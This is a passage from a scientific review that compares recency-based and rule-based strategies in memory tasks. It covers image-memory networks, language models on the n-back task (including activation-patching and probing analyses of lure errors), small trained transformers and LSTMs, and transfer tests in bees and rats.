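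The lure's lag in images did rise, from 1 to 9, so a trace that fades with every later image would have become weaker. But the sample's lag rose from 2 to 17, so with sixteen distractors the lure's trace would be stronger than the sample's and weaker than a lone distractor's. The models always accepted both the sample and the lone distractor. An agent that accepts any trace within a fixed range must also accept a trace between those two, yet the models rejected this lure in over 90% of trials. This rules out a fixed range for any trace that fades with time, with later images or with both, as long as every image's trace starts at the same strength.

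The results fit an agent that stores the sample more strongly than the distractors. Suppose the sample starts with a strength of 3, each distractor starts with a strength of 1, and each later image reduces a trace by 10%. A lone distractor then has a strength of 0.90 at the test. With sixteen distractors, the lure (the distractor repeated at the test) has a strength of 0.39 and the sample 0.50. An agent that accepts everything above 0.45 would accept the sample in both conditions, accept the lone distractor and reject the lure among sixteen. This agent does more than judge recency, because it treats the sample differently, but it still mistakes a distractor for the sample when too few later images have weakened the distractor's trace.

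Amit and colleagues' network works much like this, although they expected it to fail on lures if the images were new. Shetty and Kreiman's models rejected most lures among sixteen unfamiliar photographs, perhaps because the role cues let them store the sample differently.

Categorising the distractors reduced false alarms to a lone distractor from 100% to 15.3%, although the images, their order and their timing were the same. Recency alone can't explain this difference, since the distractor was equally recent in both tasks. Both tasks also used the same calibrated cut-off for "yes". The task cue could have affected how the network stored the distractor or how it computed its answer, and the experiment does not show which.

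The constant rate of 15.3% is consistent with an agent that follows the rule imperfectly, but also with one that judges elapsed time and has learned to accept an image seen 65 time units ago and reject one seen 33 units ago. This comparison cannot distinguish the two because sample age never varied.

Another experiment by Shetty and Kreiman is suitable for this test. They added blank delays of up to 256 time units after the distractors. With 64 extra units, the lure is 97 units old at the test, older than the sample was without the extra delay. An agent that accepts a fixed range of ages wide enough to include samples at 65 and 129 units would also accept this lure, but an agent following the rule would reject it. In their planned comparisons, Shetty and Kreiman instead tested whether extra delay changed the effect of the number of distractors, and they found no reliable change.

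### Longer histories with equally recent targets

The two repetition tasks contain no lures, but they can still show whether errors depend on recency or on how much the network has seen. The following rates are for online repetition detection when the final image was new. In the control condition, blanks of the same total duration replaced all the images between the first and the last.

| Images in the sequence | False alarms | False alarms with blanks |
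|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.3% | 9.7% |
| 8 | 11.1% | 9.7% |
| 16 | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| 32 | 31.9% | 9.7% |
| 64 | 51.4% | 11.1% |

Time had almost no effect, but adding images made the models more likely to treat a new image as familiar. In this experiment, however, the target (the image that would return on a "yes" trial) also became older as the sequence grew.

Shetty and Kreiman compared sequences of 16 and 64 images that were identical from the target onwards, so the longer sequences had 48 extra images before the target. Zero, three or seven images separated the target from the final image. Averaged over these three separations, the false alarm rate in online repetition detection rose from 22.2% with the shorter sequences to 52.3% with the longer ones, while the hit rate stayed between 98% and 100%. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.9% to 72.9%.

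A recency agent that keeps a separate trace of each item would show no such rise, because the new image has left no trace in either the long or the short sequence. The agent might sometimes mistake the new image for a similar one, but it would most easily confuse it with recent images, which were the same in both sequences. The extra images came at least 16 positions before the end, so their traces would have almost disappeared if traces fade rapidly. Their effect suggests that the network's sense of familiarity builds up over the whole sequence.

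The rise in false alarms has other possible causes. A larger collection of images is more likely to contain one that resembles the new image, and each image changes the association matrix, which may distort what the network retrieves. The network also receives the number of images so far as a cue, so it could have become more biased toward answering "yes" late in a sequence. The hit rate was already too high to reveal such a shift. Shetty and Kreiman acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the number of images, the number of memory updates and the state of the memory before the target appeared. The 64-image sequences were also longer than the training maximum of 32, although the table shows that false alarms had begun to rise within the training range.

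The false-alarm rate was even higher for the final repetition report, rising from 56.5% to 91.7%. This is partly because the network bases its report on the highest recognition score from the entire sequence, so one misleading score can cause a false alarm. If each image had an independent 4% chance of producing such a score, 48% of sequences with 16 images and 93% of those with 64 would lead to a false "yes". The network has a learned adjustment for the number of images, but it evidently did not compensate enough. The false-alarm rate also depends on the choice of photographs. With a different selection of images before the end, it was only 26.4% for 16 images. Online repetition detection is therefore the better test of accumulated familiarity.

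The accuracy of HebbFF depends on the interval between an item and its repetition but not on the length of the sequence. Old memories fade as new ones arrive, so the total interference levels off. Tyulmankov and colleagues also tested a version of the Bogacz-Brown model with 100 inputs and 100 neurons on their task. It was nearly perfect up to about 100 stored items, then began to classify familiar items as new, the opposite of the error that Shetty and Kreiman found.

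In another experiment, Shetty and Kreiman tested whether the memory itself still contained the information needed to recognise a repetition. They built pairs of histories of 7, 15 or 31 images that differed in only one earlier object. They used the same stored memory to calculate recognition scores for a repeated image and a new one. The repeated image received the higher score in 96.35% of comparisons. Cosine similarity alone ranked the two correctly in 99.42%.

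The memory can therefore distinguish repeated images from new ones even when the network's "yes" or "no" is unreliable. If new images score higher as the history grows, a fixed cut-off will produce more false alarms, even though the repeated image still scores higher than they do. But better ranking would not solve the problem of lures because, as Shetty and Kreiman point out, familiarity signals cannot replace matching an image to the designated sample.

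### Comparing memory systems

To find out what each kind of memory contributes, Shetty and Kreiman trained versions of the network with only the activity state or only the associations. They also trained two other architectures, a Transformer and Gated DeltaNet. The Transformer keeps a separate record of every image and can use all of them when it answers, so its memory grows with the sequence. Gated DeltaNet has a recurrent memory of fixed size. The scores below are averages over three trained models of each type. They are balanced accuracies, except for matching while categorising, where they are the percentage of trials with every answer correct.

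| Model | Sample matching | Matching through distraction | Matching while categorising | Final repetition report | Online repetition detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both memories | 90.7 | 87.6 | 44.9 | 67.0 | 76.8 |
| Activity only | 91.8 | 91.6 | 43.2 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| Associations only | 91.6 | 88.3 | 45.6 | 69.3 | 75.9 |
| Transformer | 90.6 | 88.4 | 40.6 | 67.2 | 83.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 90.6 | 89.5 | 43.3 | 60.4 | 69.2 |

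The activity-only model did best in matching through distraction and worst in online repetition detection, where it scored about 12.5 percentage points below the full network. An activity state of 64 numbers may be enough to hold a single protected item, but a long list of images needs more storage. The associations-only model scored higher than the full network on four of the five tasks, so having both memories brought little overall benefit. On the fifth task, online repetition detection, the full network led by less than one percentage point.

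The Transformer's advantage in online repetition detection is consistent with it keeping a separate record of each image. But the models also differed in memory size, computation and training convergence, so architecture may not be the only cause. The activity-only and associations-only models each trained with only one type of memory, so their scores do not show how much the full network relies on each type. Measuring that would require disabling one type in the full network after training.

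These comparisons combine all wrong test images in a task. A model can score well in matching through distraction by rejecting new images while accepting many lures, so the table does not show which type of memory is best at rejecting lures. Determining that would require the rate at which each model accepts lures.

Shetty and Kreiman describe their results as exploratory because they had already examined the test photographs in earlier work. Their intervals reflect variation among photographs but not the differences that retraining might produce, and three models are too few to estimate those differences well. All of the models also received explicit cues about the task, the trial boundaries and the role of each image, whereas the recurrent networks of Tsuda and colleagues had no role cue. Repeating the lure test on the image-memory models without the role cue would show how much of their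 success with sixteen distractors depends on it.

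## Language models on the n-back task

A language model, a network trained to continue text, can attempt a memory task without being trained on it. The experimenter explains the task in the prompt, usually adds some solved examples, and then presents the items as text. The model's weights stay fixed, so it relies on the instructions and examples instead of the rewards used to train the recurrent networks.

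In *n*-back, a lure can be a single position away from the target, the item *n* positions back. An agent that relies on having seen an item recently will make many more false alarms on such lures than on other non-matches. The lag of the lure also matters, because different strategies fail at different lags:

| Last appearance of the letter in 2-back | Rule | 1-back responder | Accepts any recent repetition |
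|---|---|---|---|
| 1 back | no | yes | yes |
| 2 back | yes | no | yes |
| 3 back | no | no | yes |
| Not recently | no | no | no |

Most language models are transformers, which keep the whole sequence available in their input. They look back at it through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier position *j* a score *s*ⱼ and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

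*a*ⱼ = e^(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ e^(*s*ₖ)

The head then passes on the weighted average of what those positions contain. When a transformer accepts a lure, the target is therefore still available, and the model has either failed to find it or failed to use it properly.

### Scoring the answers against rival tasks

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working memory capacity of ChatGPT*, found that GPT-3.5's performance fell sharply from 1-back to 3-back. They concluded that the model could hold about three items in memory, similar to humans. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, questioned this conclusion because a model that misunderstands the task would also score badly.

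The study used the same 50 sequences for each task, with 24 letters and 8 matches per sequence, and showed the model a solved sequence first. The model had to name the letters it was comparing. For example, in a 2-back task with the letters p, f, m, f, the correct answer for the last letter is "f and f are identical". The answer "f and m are different" is wrong, but would be correct in a 1-back task.

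Hu and Lewis scored each set of answers against several tasks by counting, for each distance *m*, how often the named letter was the one *m* positions back, whatever *n* the instructions specified. For open models, whose probabilities they could read, they also wrote out complete sets of answers for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back and measured which set the model assigned the highest probability after instructions for a particular *n*.

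The following scores are the proportion of steps at which a model named the correct letter.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Qwen 1.5 14B instead performed 1-back almost perfectly when the instructions asked for 2-back or 3-back. It assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers even after being given a solved 2-back sequence. Gemma 2 27B assigned the highest probability to the 2-back answers only when given the solved sequence, while Llama 3.1 70B did so from the instructions alone.

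"Same" and "different" answers alone would have hidden most of this. A model that does the 1-back task on a 2-back sequence misses nearly all of the 8 matches but correctly rejects most of the 16 non-matches, so it can still score about 67%.

### What happened to the GPT-3.5 memory limit

Gemma 2 27B, which scored about as well as GPT-3.5, began the 2-back sequences with the right task, but halfway through, its answers fitted 1-back better than 2-back. Hu and Lewis suspected that the model was imitating its own mistakes, so they filled in its earlier answers with 1-back responses. The more of these it received, the more it favoured 1-back for the remaining letters. Filling in correct answers had a smaller effect on what followed.

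Averaging over the whole sequence mixes early correct answers with later 1-back answers, so the result looks like a partial memory failure. Hu and Lewis state that GPT-3.5 also drifted toward 1-back answers, although the curves they plot for this level of performance come from Gemma. They conclude that models perform poorly on 2-back and 3-back at least partly because they have difficulty understanding the task and keeping to it. A falling score alone therefore does not establish a memory limit of three items.

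A model that performs 1-back instead of 2-back could still have a memory problem. It might understand the instructions but fall back on the most recent letter because it can't find the one two positions back. Hu and Lewis address this possibility for Qwen 1.5 14B by giving it sequences of only four letters and correcting it after each one. The model never got two sequences in a row right in ten attempts, which they take as evidence that it did not understand the task.

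In another test, Hu and Lewis asked the models to list the last *n* letters before comparing. Accuracy rose considerably, including for the weakest models, so the models had access to the earlier letters. Hu and Lewis do not consider this a fair version of the task, since people would not have time to recite the letters at every step.

Llama 3.1 70B continued to favour the correct task up to 9-back. At 10-back it named the correct letter 57.1% of the time, or 71.7% if the prompt first gave solved examples of every task from 1-back upwards. Its "same" or "different" answers were correct 71.9% of the time without this series of examples and 84.8% with it. The 71.9% is only about five points above the 67% that a model would score by always answering "different".

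### A 1-back strategy behind a 2-back score

Scoring against rival tasks also works when the model gives only a one-word or one-symbol answer. In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and a related model that accepts images. Each item was a grid with an X in one cell, shown as text or as an image, and the model had to judge whether the X was in the same cell as *n* grids earlier. Half the items were matches.

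For each answer, the researchers calculated a score for how much more likely the model was to answer "match" than "non-match". They then used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well this score separated items that repeated the cell one, two or three grids back from those that did not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen match receives a higher score than a randomly chosen non-match, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

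The models' preferences fitted 1-back best under all three sets of instructions (1-back, 2-back and 3-back). Under the 2-back and 3-back instructions, the AUC for the correct task fell towards 0.5, so the preferences contained little information about the correct comparison. Changing the cut-off for "match" therefore could not have made the models perform well.

The models had difficulty with recent repetitions even in 1-back. In grids of 4 × 4 cells or larger, they were worse at telling matches from non-matches when the non-match's cell had appeared in the last three grids. In 3 × 3 grids, where repetitions are frequent, they answered "non-match" to almost everything in more than half of the sequences. This gives 50% accuracy and no false alarms, so a low false-alarm rate can't be interpreted without the hit rate.

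### Fifteen models and four lures per sequence

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (October 2026), Dongyu Gong, who had also led the GPT-3.5 study, added lures to the letter task and examined what happened inside the models when they made errors. He tested 15 models (seven Pythia, four GPT-2 and four Qwen2.5) with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters.

Each sequence had 24 letters drawn from 20 consonants, including four lures, which were letters that matched an earlier one at *n* − 1, *n* + 1 or another wrong distance. The prompt contained a one-sentence instruction, three solved sequences and the test sequence. The correct answers to all earlier letters were filled in, so a model could not drift by copying its own mistakes. Gong used 200 sequences to set the cut-off for "match" and another 1,000 to test each model at each *n*.

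He measured performance with d′ ("d prime"), which compares the hit rate *H* with the false-alarm rate *F*:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here z converts a proportion into the value below which that proportion of a standard normal distribution lies. An agent that answers "match" at the same rate for matches and non-matches has a d′ of 0, however much it favours one answer.

In 2-back, Pythia-1b had a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.21, so its d′ was about z(0.90) − z(0.21) = 1.28 + 0.81 = 2.09 (Gong gives 2.06, from unrounded rates). But it accepted 83% of the lures at *n* ± 1 and only 4% of other non-matches. For the lures alone, d′ is 1.28 − 0.95 = 0.33, and for the other non-matches it is 1.28 + 1.75 = 3.03. The overall d′ therefore combines near-failure on lures with good performance on everything else, and it would change with the proportion of lures.

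The table gives 2-back results for six of the 15 models. The last column is the AUC of the model's own preference for matches over lures.

| Model | Hits | False alarms, lures at *n* ± 1 | False alarms, other | d′ | Matches v. lures, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 93% | 96% | 8% | 2.08 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-1b | 90% | 83% | 4% | 2.06 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 87% | 64% | 3% | 1.93 | 0.74 |
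| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88% | 65% | 1% | 2.18 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 64% | 6% | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | not reported | 63% | 1% | 2.42 | 0.81 |

The smallest GPT-2 accepted lures slightly more often than true matches. Its 2-back answers resemble those of an agent that accepts any recent repetition. However, its d′ was higher than that of Qwen2.5-7B, which could at least partly distinguish matches from lures.

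All 15 models did worse as *n* grew. The median d′ was 2.57 in 1-back, 0.91 in 4-back and 0.52 in 6-back. Gong checked whether the models had switched to a different task by finding the *k*-back rule that best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting rule differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all with small models at *n* = 4 or above. Liang and colleagues had found the opposite with Qwen2.5-7B, but they gave it no solved examples and used grids instead of letters.

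Gong's check can't rule out a familiarity strategy, though, because "accept any recent repetition" is not a *k*-back rule. For example, a 2-back sequence of 24 letters might contain 8 matches, 2 lures at lag 1, 2 lures at lag 3 and no other repetitions. An agent that accepts every repetition would agree with the 2-back rule on 20 letters (83%), and with the 1-back and 3-back rules on only 14 each (58%). 2-back therefore fits best, even though the agent doesn't use position.

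Gong combines the two kinds of lure in the published rates. Separate rates would also help, because a preference for the most recent letters predicts more false alarms at *n* − 1 than at *n* + 1, whereas confusion between neighbouring positions could affect both equally.

### Two explanations for accepting a lure

One explanation for why a model accepts a lure is that its attention falls partly on the wrong letter. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained small transformers on *n*-back and proposed that attention might limit their performance. Attention divides a fixed total weight among positions, so some of it can go to the target's neighbours. If the target's score is 3 above the scores of 23 other positions that are all equal, it receives only 47% of the weight, and it needs a lead of about 6 to receive 95%.

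The alternative is interference, in which attention finds the right item but the content of other items mixes with it and corrupts the decision. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this account in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. Across a diverse set of language models, errors were biased towards recent items, and the models represented several items in an entangled form. Suppressing information about the items' content improved performance. Xiong and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to perform their tasks perfectly, so the transformer architecture does not by itself impose the limit.

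Both accounts predict errors on neighbouring items, and attention averaged over all trials can't show which items a model attends to when it makes a mistake. Gong therefore first identified the attention heads the model uses for the task, then examined their attention on individual errors.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching copies part of a network's activity from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. In 2-back, the letters r, t, r require "match" for the last r. Replacing the first r with k changes the correct answer to "no match" without changing anything else. The procedure has four steps:

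1. Run the model on the original sequence and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run it on the altered sequence and record its preference for "match" over "no match".
3. Run the altered sequence again, but replace the output of one head with the saved output from the original run. The rest of the network continues from there as usual.
4. Calculate how much of the original preference returns, then repeat the procedure for every other head.

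The proportion restored is

(patched − altered) / (original − altered)

If the preference is +3 in the original run, −2 in the altered one and +1 after patching, the head has restored 3/5, or 60%, of the difference. In Gong's 2-back tests, the most important head alone restored between 16% and 73% of the difference, depending on the model. The same head was usually the most important at every *n*.

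Patching identifies attention heads whose output can change the model's decision. A researcher can then check whether those heads attended to the target on each error, which can't be determined from the answers alone. If they did, the model found the right item but failed later, when reading it out.

If copying one head's output restores the answer, that output is enough to shift the decision, but other heads may normally have the same effect. Gong therefore also disabled the ten most important heads by replacing their outputs with averages. This lowered d′ by a median of 0.93, while disabling ten random heads from the same layers had a median effect of zero.

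Patching also can't show which rule a head implements. Changing the first r to k removes the repetition entirely, so the procedure may select heads that detect any recent r as well as heads that compare the last letter with the one two positions back. A stricter version would use one sequence with r two positions back and another with r at a lure position, and look for the heads that change the answer between them.

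### Finding the right letter and misreading it

Gong counted the target as located if its line in the prompt received at least as much attention as either neighbouring line, averaged over the five most important heads. The heads located the target in about 90% of correctly answered matches. Among misses (matches that the model rejected), the median proportion in which the heads did not locate the target was only 16% in 2-back, 7% in 3-back and 8% in 4-back.

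He then trained a classifier to read the answer from the heads' output. On 41% to 57% of the misses, attention was on the target but the output already indicated "no match". On another 27% to 43%, the output indicated the correct answer, but later layers lost it. These misses are evidence against the precision account, although the test for locating the target is lenient. A head that gave 30% of its attention to the target and 29% to each neighbour would pass.

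Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, is an exception to the medians. Its attention was off target on 68% of misses in 2-back and 51% in 3-back. Disabling ten of the important heads lowered its d′ by only 0.48 in 2-back and 0.17 in 3-back, so those heads matter less in this model. Other heads may have located the target, so the result does not support the precision account either. But Gong's claim that every model shows the same pattern is too strong for this part of the evidence.

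By contrast, on 91% to 96% of false alarms to lures, the errors that matter most for recency, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target. Gong explains that these heads search for an earlier copy of the current letter, which on a lure trial is at the lure. Finding the copy there is not in itself an error, because the model must still check how far back it was.

To find out whether the models had this information, Gong trained a linear probe to tell matches from lures. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the network's activity at the current letter. In 2-back, its median AUC was 1.00, compared with 0.63 for the models' own preferences, and it correctly identified a median of 95% of the lures the models had accepted. In 3-back, that share was 86%, and only 53% for the smallest GPT-2.

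Most of these models thus computed whether the letter was at the target or at a lure, but hardly used the result. Their behaviour resembled a familiarity strategy even though they had the information needed to apply the rule. If storage had failed, a probe could not have recovered the lost item or position. Stored information need not influence an answer, as in the LSTMs of Tsuda and colleagues, which kept the distractors in their activity while answering correctly.

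A successful probe can't show that the network itself could use the information. The probe is trained on labelled examples of the relevant distinction, and Gong took the best result from nine depths in the network. A more direct test would be to strengthen the signal the probe found and check whether the model then rejects more lures. Gong's interventions changed attention and letter content instead.

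### Sharpening attention or removing distractors

If imprecise attention were the cause, sharpening it should improve performance. Gong divided the attention scores of the top three heads by 0.67 before the model converted them into weights, which puts more weight on the highest scores. The median gain in d′ was only 0.05.

To remove interference, he then averaged the network's activity for each of the 20 letters and found the directions in which these averages differed. For every earlier letter except the target, he halved the activity along those directions, which blurred the letter's identity but left its position intact. This raised d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *n*, by a median of 0.60. In 2-back and 3-back, the median false-alarm rate fell from 0.23 to 0.09, while the hit rate barely changed (0.81 before, 0.83 after). Doing the same along random directions had almost no effect.

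Gong explains the difference with a simple model of the decision:

d′ = (*S* + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

*S* is the signal from the target, α is the proportion of distractor content removed, and β is the bias that distractors introduce, which is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". σ_D is the noise from distractors, and σ_z is the noise from other sources. For example, with *S* = 3, β = −1, σ_D = 1 and σ_z = 0.7, d′ rises from 1.64 with no removal to 2.91 when α is one half. Sharpening a few heads can remove only the small share of distractor content that comes through them. By the formula, removing all distractor content should help most, but complete removal gave a smaller median gain, 0.46, and Gong does not explain why.

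The comparison supports the interference account less strongly than it appears to. The experimenter has to specify the target letter so that the procedure can leave it clear and blur the others. An agent that accepts any repetition will then answer most trials correctly, because the only clear repetition left is a match. A model that attended to the lure would also improve, because the lure is blurred. The intervention confirms that the content of distractors causes false alarms, but both accounts predict this.

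Sharpening, unlike blurring the distractors, did not use the experimenter's knowledge of where the target is. A fairer comparison would force the heads to attend to the target, or remove interference without using that knowledge. Gong tried something close to the second option by repeating a procedure from Xiong and colleagues, which removes a single direction at the position where the model answers. The median gain was 0.11, a fifth of the gain from blurring the distractors. The evidence against the precision account therefore comes mainly from the misses and the small effect of sharpening.

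### Small transformers trained from scratch

Attention limited performance in the smallest networks. Gong trained 300 transformers with a single attention layer on *n*-back, 50 for each *n* from 1 to 6. Each network computed a weighted average of the letters' contributions, then applied only a linear decision. The average d′ fell from 2.67 in 1-back to 2.15 in 6-back.

A short calculation shows why such a network can't simply attend to the two letters and compare them. With fixed weights, the decision is a sum *f*(current letter) + *g*(target letter). For two letters A and B,

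[*f*(A) + *g*(A)] + [*f*(B) + *g*(B)] = [*f*(A) + *g*(B)] + [*f*(B) + *g*(A)]

The two matches on the left have the same total as the two non-matches on the right, so the sum cannot be higher for both matches than for both non-matches. The network can detect a match only if its attention weights change when the letters are equal. When Gong fixed the weights on the current letter and the target, the network attended to the right positions but could not compare the letters, and d′ fell to within 0.07 of zero.

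The precision account predicted, more specifically, that networks that favoured the target's position more strongly over its neighbours would make fewer false alarms to lures, but the correlation was only −0.03.

Adding a second layer solved the problem for networks that learned their own code for position, which reached a d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every *n*. The first layer can copy the letter *n* positions earlier to the current position, and the second can compare the two letters. Two-layer networks with a built-in bias towards nearer positions reached only 1.3 to 1.8. With such a bias, a head that attends to a particular letter always gives the most weight to its most recent copy, so it cannot pick out the copy two or more positions back.

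This copying step may explain why Llama 3.1 70B did so well in Hu and Lewis's study. Their format required it to write the letter from *n* positions back before answering "identical" or "different", which separates finding the letter from comparing it. Gong's models had to answer immediately. But the two studies used different models, so the format may not be the reason.

Gong also trained recurrent networks on the task. LSTMs with 512 units had a d′ of at least 7.9 at every *n*, while the d′ of those with 32 units fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as *n* increased. An LSTM has to hold all earlier letters in its activity, so the small networks plausibly did worse because they ran out of storage. Probing them for the target letter could show whether they had lost it.

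### Stronger models

The largest model in Gong's study has 14 billion parameters and belongs to a family released in 2024. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, May 2026) reports *n*-back results for stronger models. Averaged over 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, Claude Opus 4.6 was correct on 97.6% of letters and GPT-5.4 on 93.1%, compared with 86.6% for 50 human participants. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 99.6%, or 100% when it could reason before answering.

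Some of the other scores are hard to interpret as measures of memory. Llama 3.3 70B scored 31.5% and one version of Qwen3-30B scored 0%, far below what guessing between two answers would give. Such low scores suggest a problem with the instructions or the answer format. The prompt that Wang and colleagues print explains only the 1-back rule, although the test also included 2-back and 3-back.

The reported accuracy does not separate lures from other non-matches, so it cannot show whether the models still accept recent repetitions. If one letter in six were a lure and the models' only errors were accepting lures as matches, Claude Opus 4.6 would have accepted 14% of the lures and GPT-5.4 41%. If the sequences contained hardly any lures, the scores would be even less informative.

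Increasing model size alone does not remove interference in a related task. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters on retrieving information despite interference from earlier items. Accuracy declined steadily with the logarithm of the amount of interference, without levelling off.

No 2026 study of *n*-back in frontier models seems to report false alarms to lures separately or to apply activation patching to those models. Researchers can measure lure errors from the models' answers alone, but patching requires access to a model's internal activity, which the developers of Claude and GPT-5.4 do not give to outside researchers.

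## Tests with new items, lengths and delays

A transfer test gives a trained agent items, list lengths or delays that were absent from its training. Each change makes only some strategies fail. Success with new items rules out memorised combinations but not recency, because a new item leaves a fading trace just as a familiar one does.

Three agents trained on Match-First with lists of four illustrate this. The first has memorised the answer for every pair of first and last items. The second is the precise version of the fading-trace agent described earlier, with a noise of 0.03 and an accepted range of 0.25 to 0.42. The third applies the rule. The table gives their accuracy when half the trials are matches and the other half test each distractor position equally often.

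| Agent | Four items, old | Four items, new | Five items, old | Five items, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised pairs | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Fading trace | 99% | 99% | 52% | 52% |
| Rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With new items, the memoriser has no stored answers and must guess, while the trace agent performs as well as before. In lists of five, the sample is at lag 4, where its trace has faded to 0.24. The trace agent accepts only 37% of the samples but 99% of the distractors at lag 3. The memoriser performs as well with the extra item, provided it can still identify the first one. An experiment therefore needs both new items and longer lists to exclude the two strategies.

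Shetty and Kreiman's models transferred to new items without applying the rule. In a task that required matching through distraction, they were accurate on unfamiliar photographs but accepted every lone distractor.

### Honeybees: sameness and difference

Researchers have long treated transfer to new items as the main evidence that an animal has learned a relation. Giurfa (2021) reviews the honeybee experiments in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*. In the first experiment, bees performed the two Y-maze tasks that Cope and colleagues later simulated. To reach sugar solution, the bees had to choose the item that matched the sample in one task (sameness) and the other item in the second task (difference).

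For the sameness task, one group of bees trained for 60 trials with blue and yellow discs and another with vertical and horizontal gratings. The researchers then gave each group the other group's items, and both groups chose the matching ones. The sameness relation also transferred between odours and colours. In *same difference*, Lee reports a p-value below 0.0001 for colour matching in training, which rules out guessing but does not measure how often the bees chose correctly.

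Giurfa argues that simple association can't explain the transfer, since a learned link between one item and sugar doesn't help with an item the bee has never encountered. He also rejects flower constancy, the habit of returning to the same kind of flower, as an explanation. That habit depends on having found food there, and the sample in the maze gave no food. Flower constancy also wouldn't explain why bees can learn to avoid the item they have just seen.

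These arguments count against strategies tied to particular items, but not against recency. The sample was the item the bee had passed most recently, so a bee that chose whatever it had just seen would pick the same arm as one that compared each item with the sample. In the difference task, it would only need to avoid what it had just seen. Cope and colleagues' model of the bee brain works this way. Giurfa cites the model as evidence that a simple circuit can account for the behaviour, yet he also concludes that low-level strategies cannot explain the experiments. Both statements can be true only if detecting a repetition does not count as a low-level strategy.

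Researchers have also increased the delay by lengthening the path between the sample and the choice. The bees' memory of the sample lasted about five seconds. This doesn't show which strategy they used, because comparing items and detecting repetitions both require some trace of the sample and would fail once it had faded.

Matching by number is harder to explain by recency. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, about 20 bees trained with patterns of two and three blue dots. Each bee had to remember the sample while it flew through a one-metre tunnel, then choose the matching pattern. According to Giurfa, the bees later matched new arrays by number even when these differed from the sample in colour, shape and arrangement, although they sometimes failed when the sample had four items.

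In these tests, the correct array was not a picture the bee had just seen, so a trace of the picture could not identify it. A trace of the number still could, if a bee that has just passed three of one thing finds three of another familiar. The training scores are less informative than the transfer tests because one sample stayed in place for 20 minutes at a time, so a bee could also succeed in training by returning to the pattern that had last given it sugar.

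In another experiment, bees saw three coloured discs at once, two alike and one different. They learned to choose either the odd disc or one of the matching pair, and did so with new colours too. All the discs were in view, so the task required no memory of an earlier item, although a bee that inspected them one by one could still notice a repetition. Giurfa suggests that the bees may instead have distinguished one disc from two.

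Adding a second pattern to the tunnel and then offering it as one of the choices would test recency more directly, because this would be the kind of Match-First trial that Cope and colleagues' model can't solve.

### Rats: comparison with the previous trial

Maor, Atwell and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning*, trained five rats on a non-match rule. Each trial presented one of eight odours. A rat that then went to a fluid well received sucrose if the odour differed from the previous trial's and nothing if it was the same. At first the rats went to the well on every trial, and they needed nine or ten sessions to learn to hold back after a repeated odour. When the researchers replaced all eight odours with new ones, the rats reached 80% correct within one session.

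This rapid transfer rules out memorised answers for particular pairs of odours, but not recency, because the comparison was always with the trial just before. A rat could go to the well unless the odour seemed very recent. It might then wrongly hold back when an odour returned after two trials, but this would hardly affect its overall score.

If half of all trials are matches and the seven other odours are equally likely on the rest, an odour from two trials back appears on only one in 14 non-match trials. A rat that made an error on every such trial would lose less than four percentage points of accuracy. Plotting responses against the lag of the odour would be a better test than the overall score.

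The rats kept using their strategy after it stopped earning rewards. Maor and colleagues changed the rule so that four of the eight odours always led to a reward and the other four never did, regardless of the previous odour. While learning the new rule, the rats still went to the well more often when the odour differed from the previous one. Four control rats trained only on the new rule showed no such tendency. Hu and Lewis used a similar method with language models, scoring answers against tasks other than the instructed one. The rats' errors confirm that they had learned to respond to the previous odour, but a rat that judged only recency would have made the same errors.

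In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in predicting rewards, fewer than 5% of recorded neurons distinguished matches from non-matches in the first session, compared with 25% after training. The higher proportion persisted with the new odours. Odours already repeated in the first session, so a response to repetition that needed no training would have been present then. However, the neurons could have learned to respond to a repetition signal from another region.

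In a second experiment, Maor and colleagues silenced this region in five rats during the sessions with new odours. These rats did worse on the non-match rule than five controls. Applying the strategy to new odours therefore depended on the region, but we cannot tell from this result which strategy the rats used.

### Kea and pigeons: different shortcuts behind good scores

Ravignani, Westphal-Fitch and colleagues (2015), in *More than one way to see it*, tried to identify each bird's strategy. They tested ten kea (a New Zealand parrot) and ten pigeons with rows of tiles from two categories, A and B. Half the birds of each species earned food for choosing alternating rows such as ABAB, and the other half for choosing blocks such as AABB. The training rows had four or six tiles. The test rows included longer patterns, blocks of unequal length, reversed rows, and rows of only As or only Bs.

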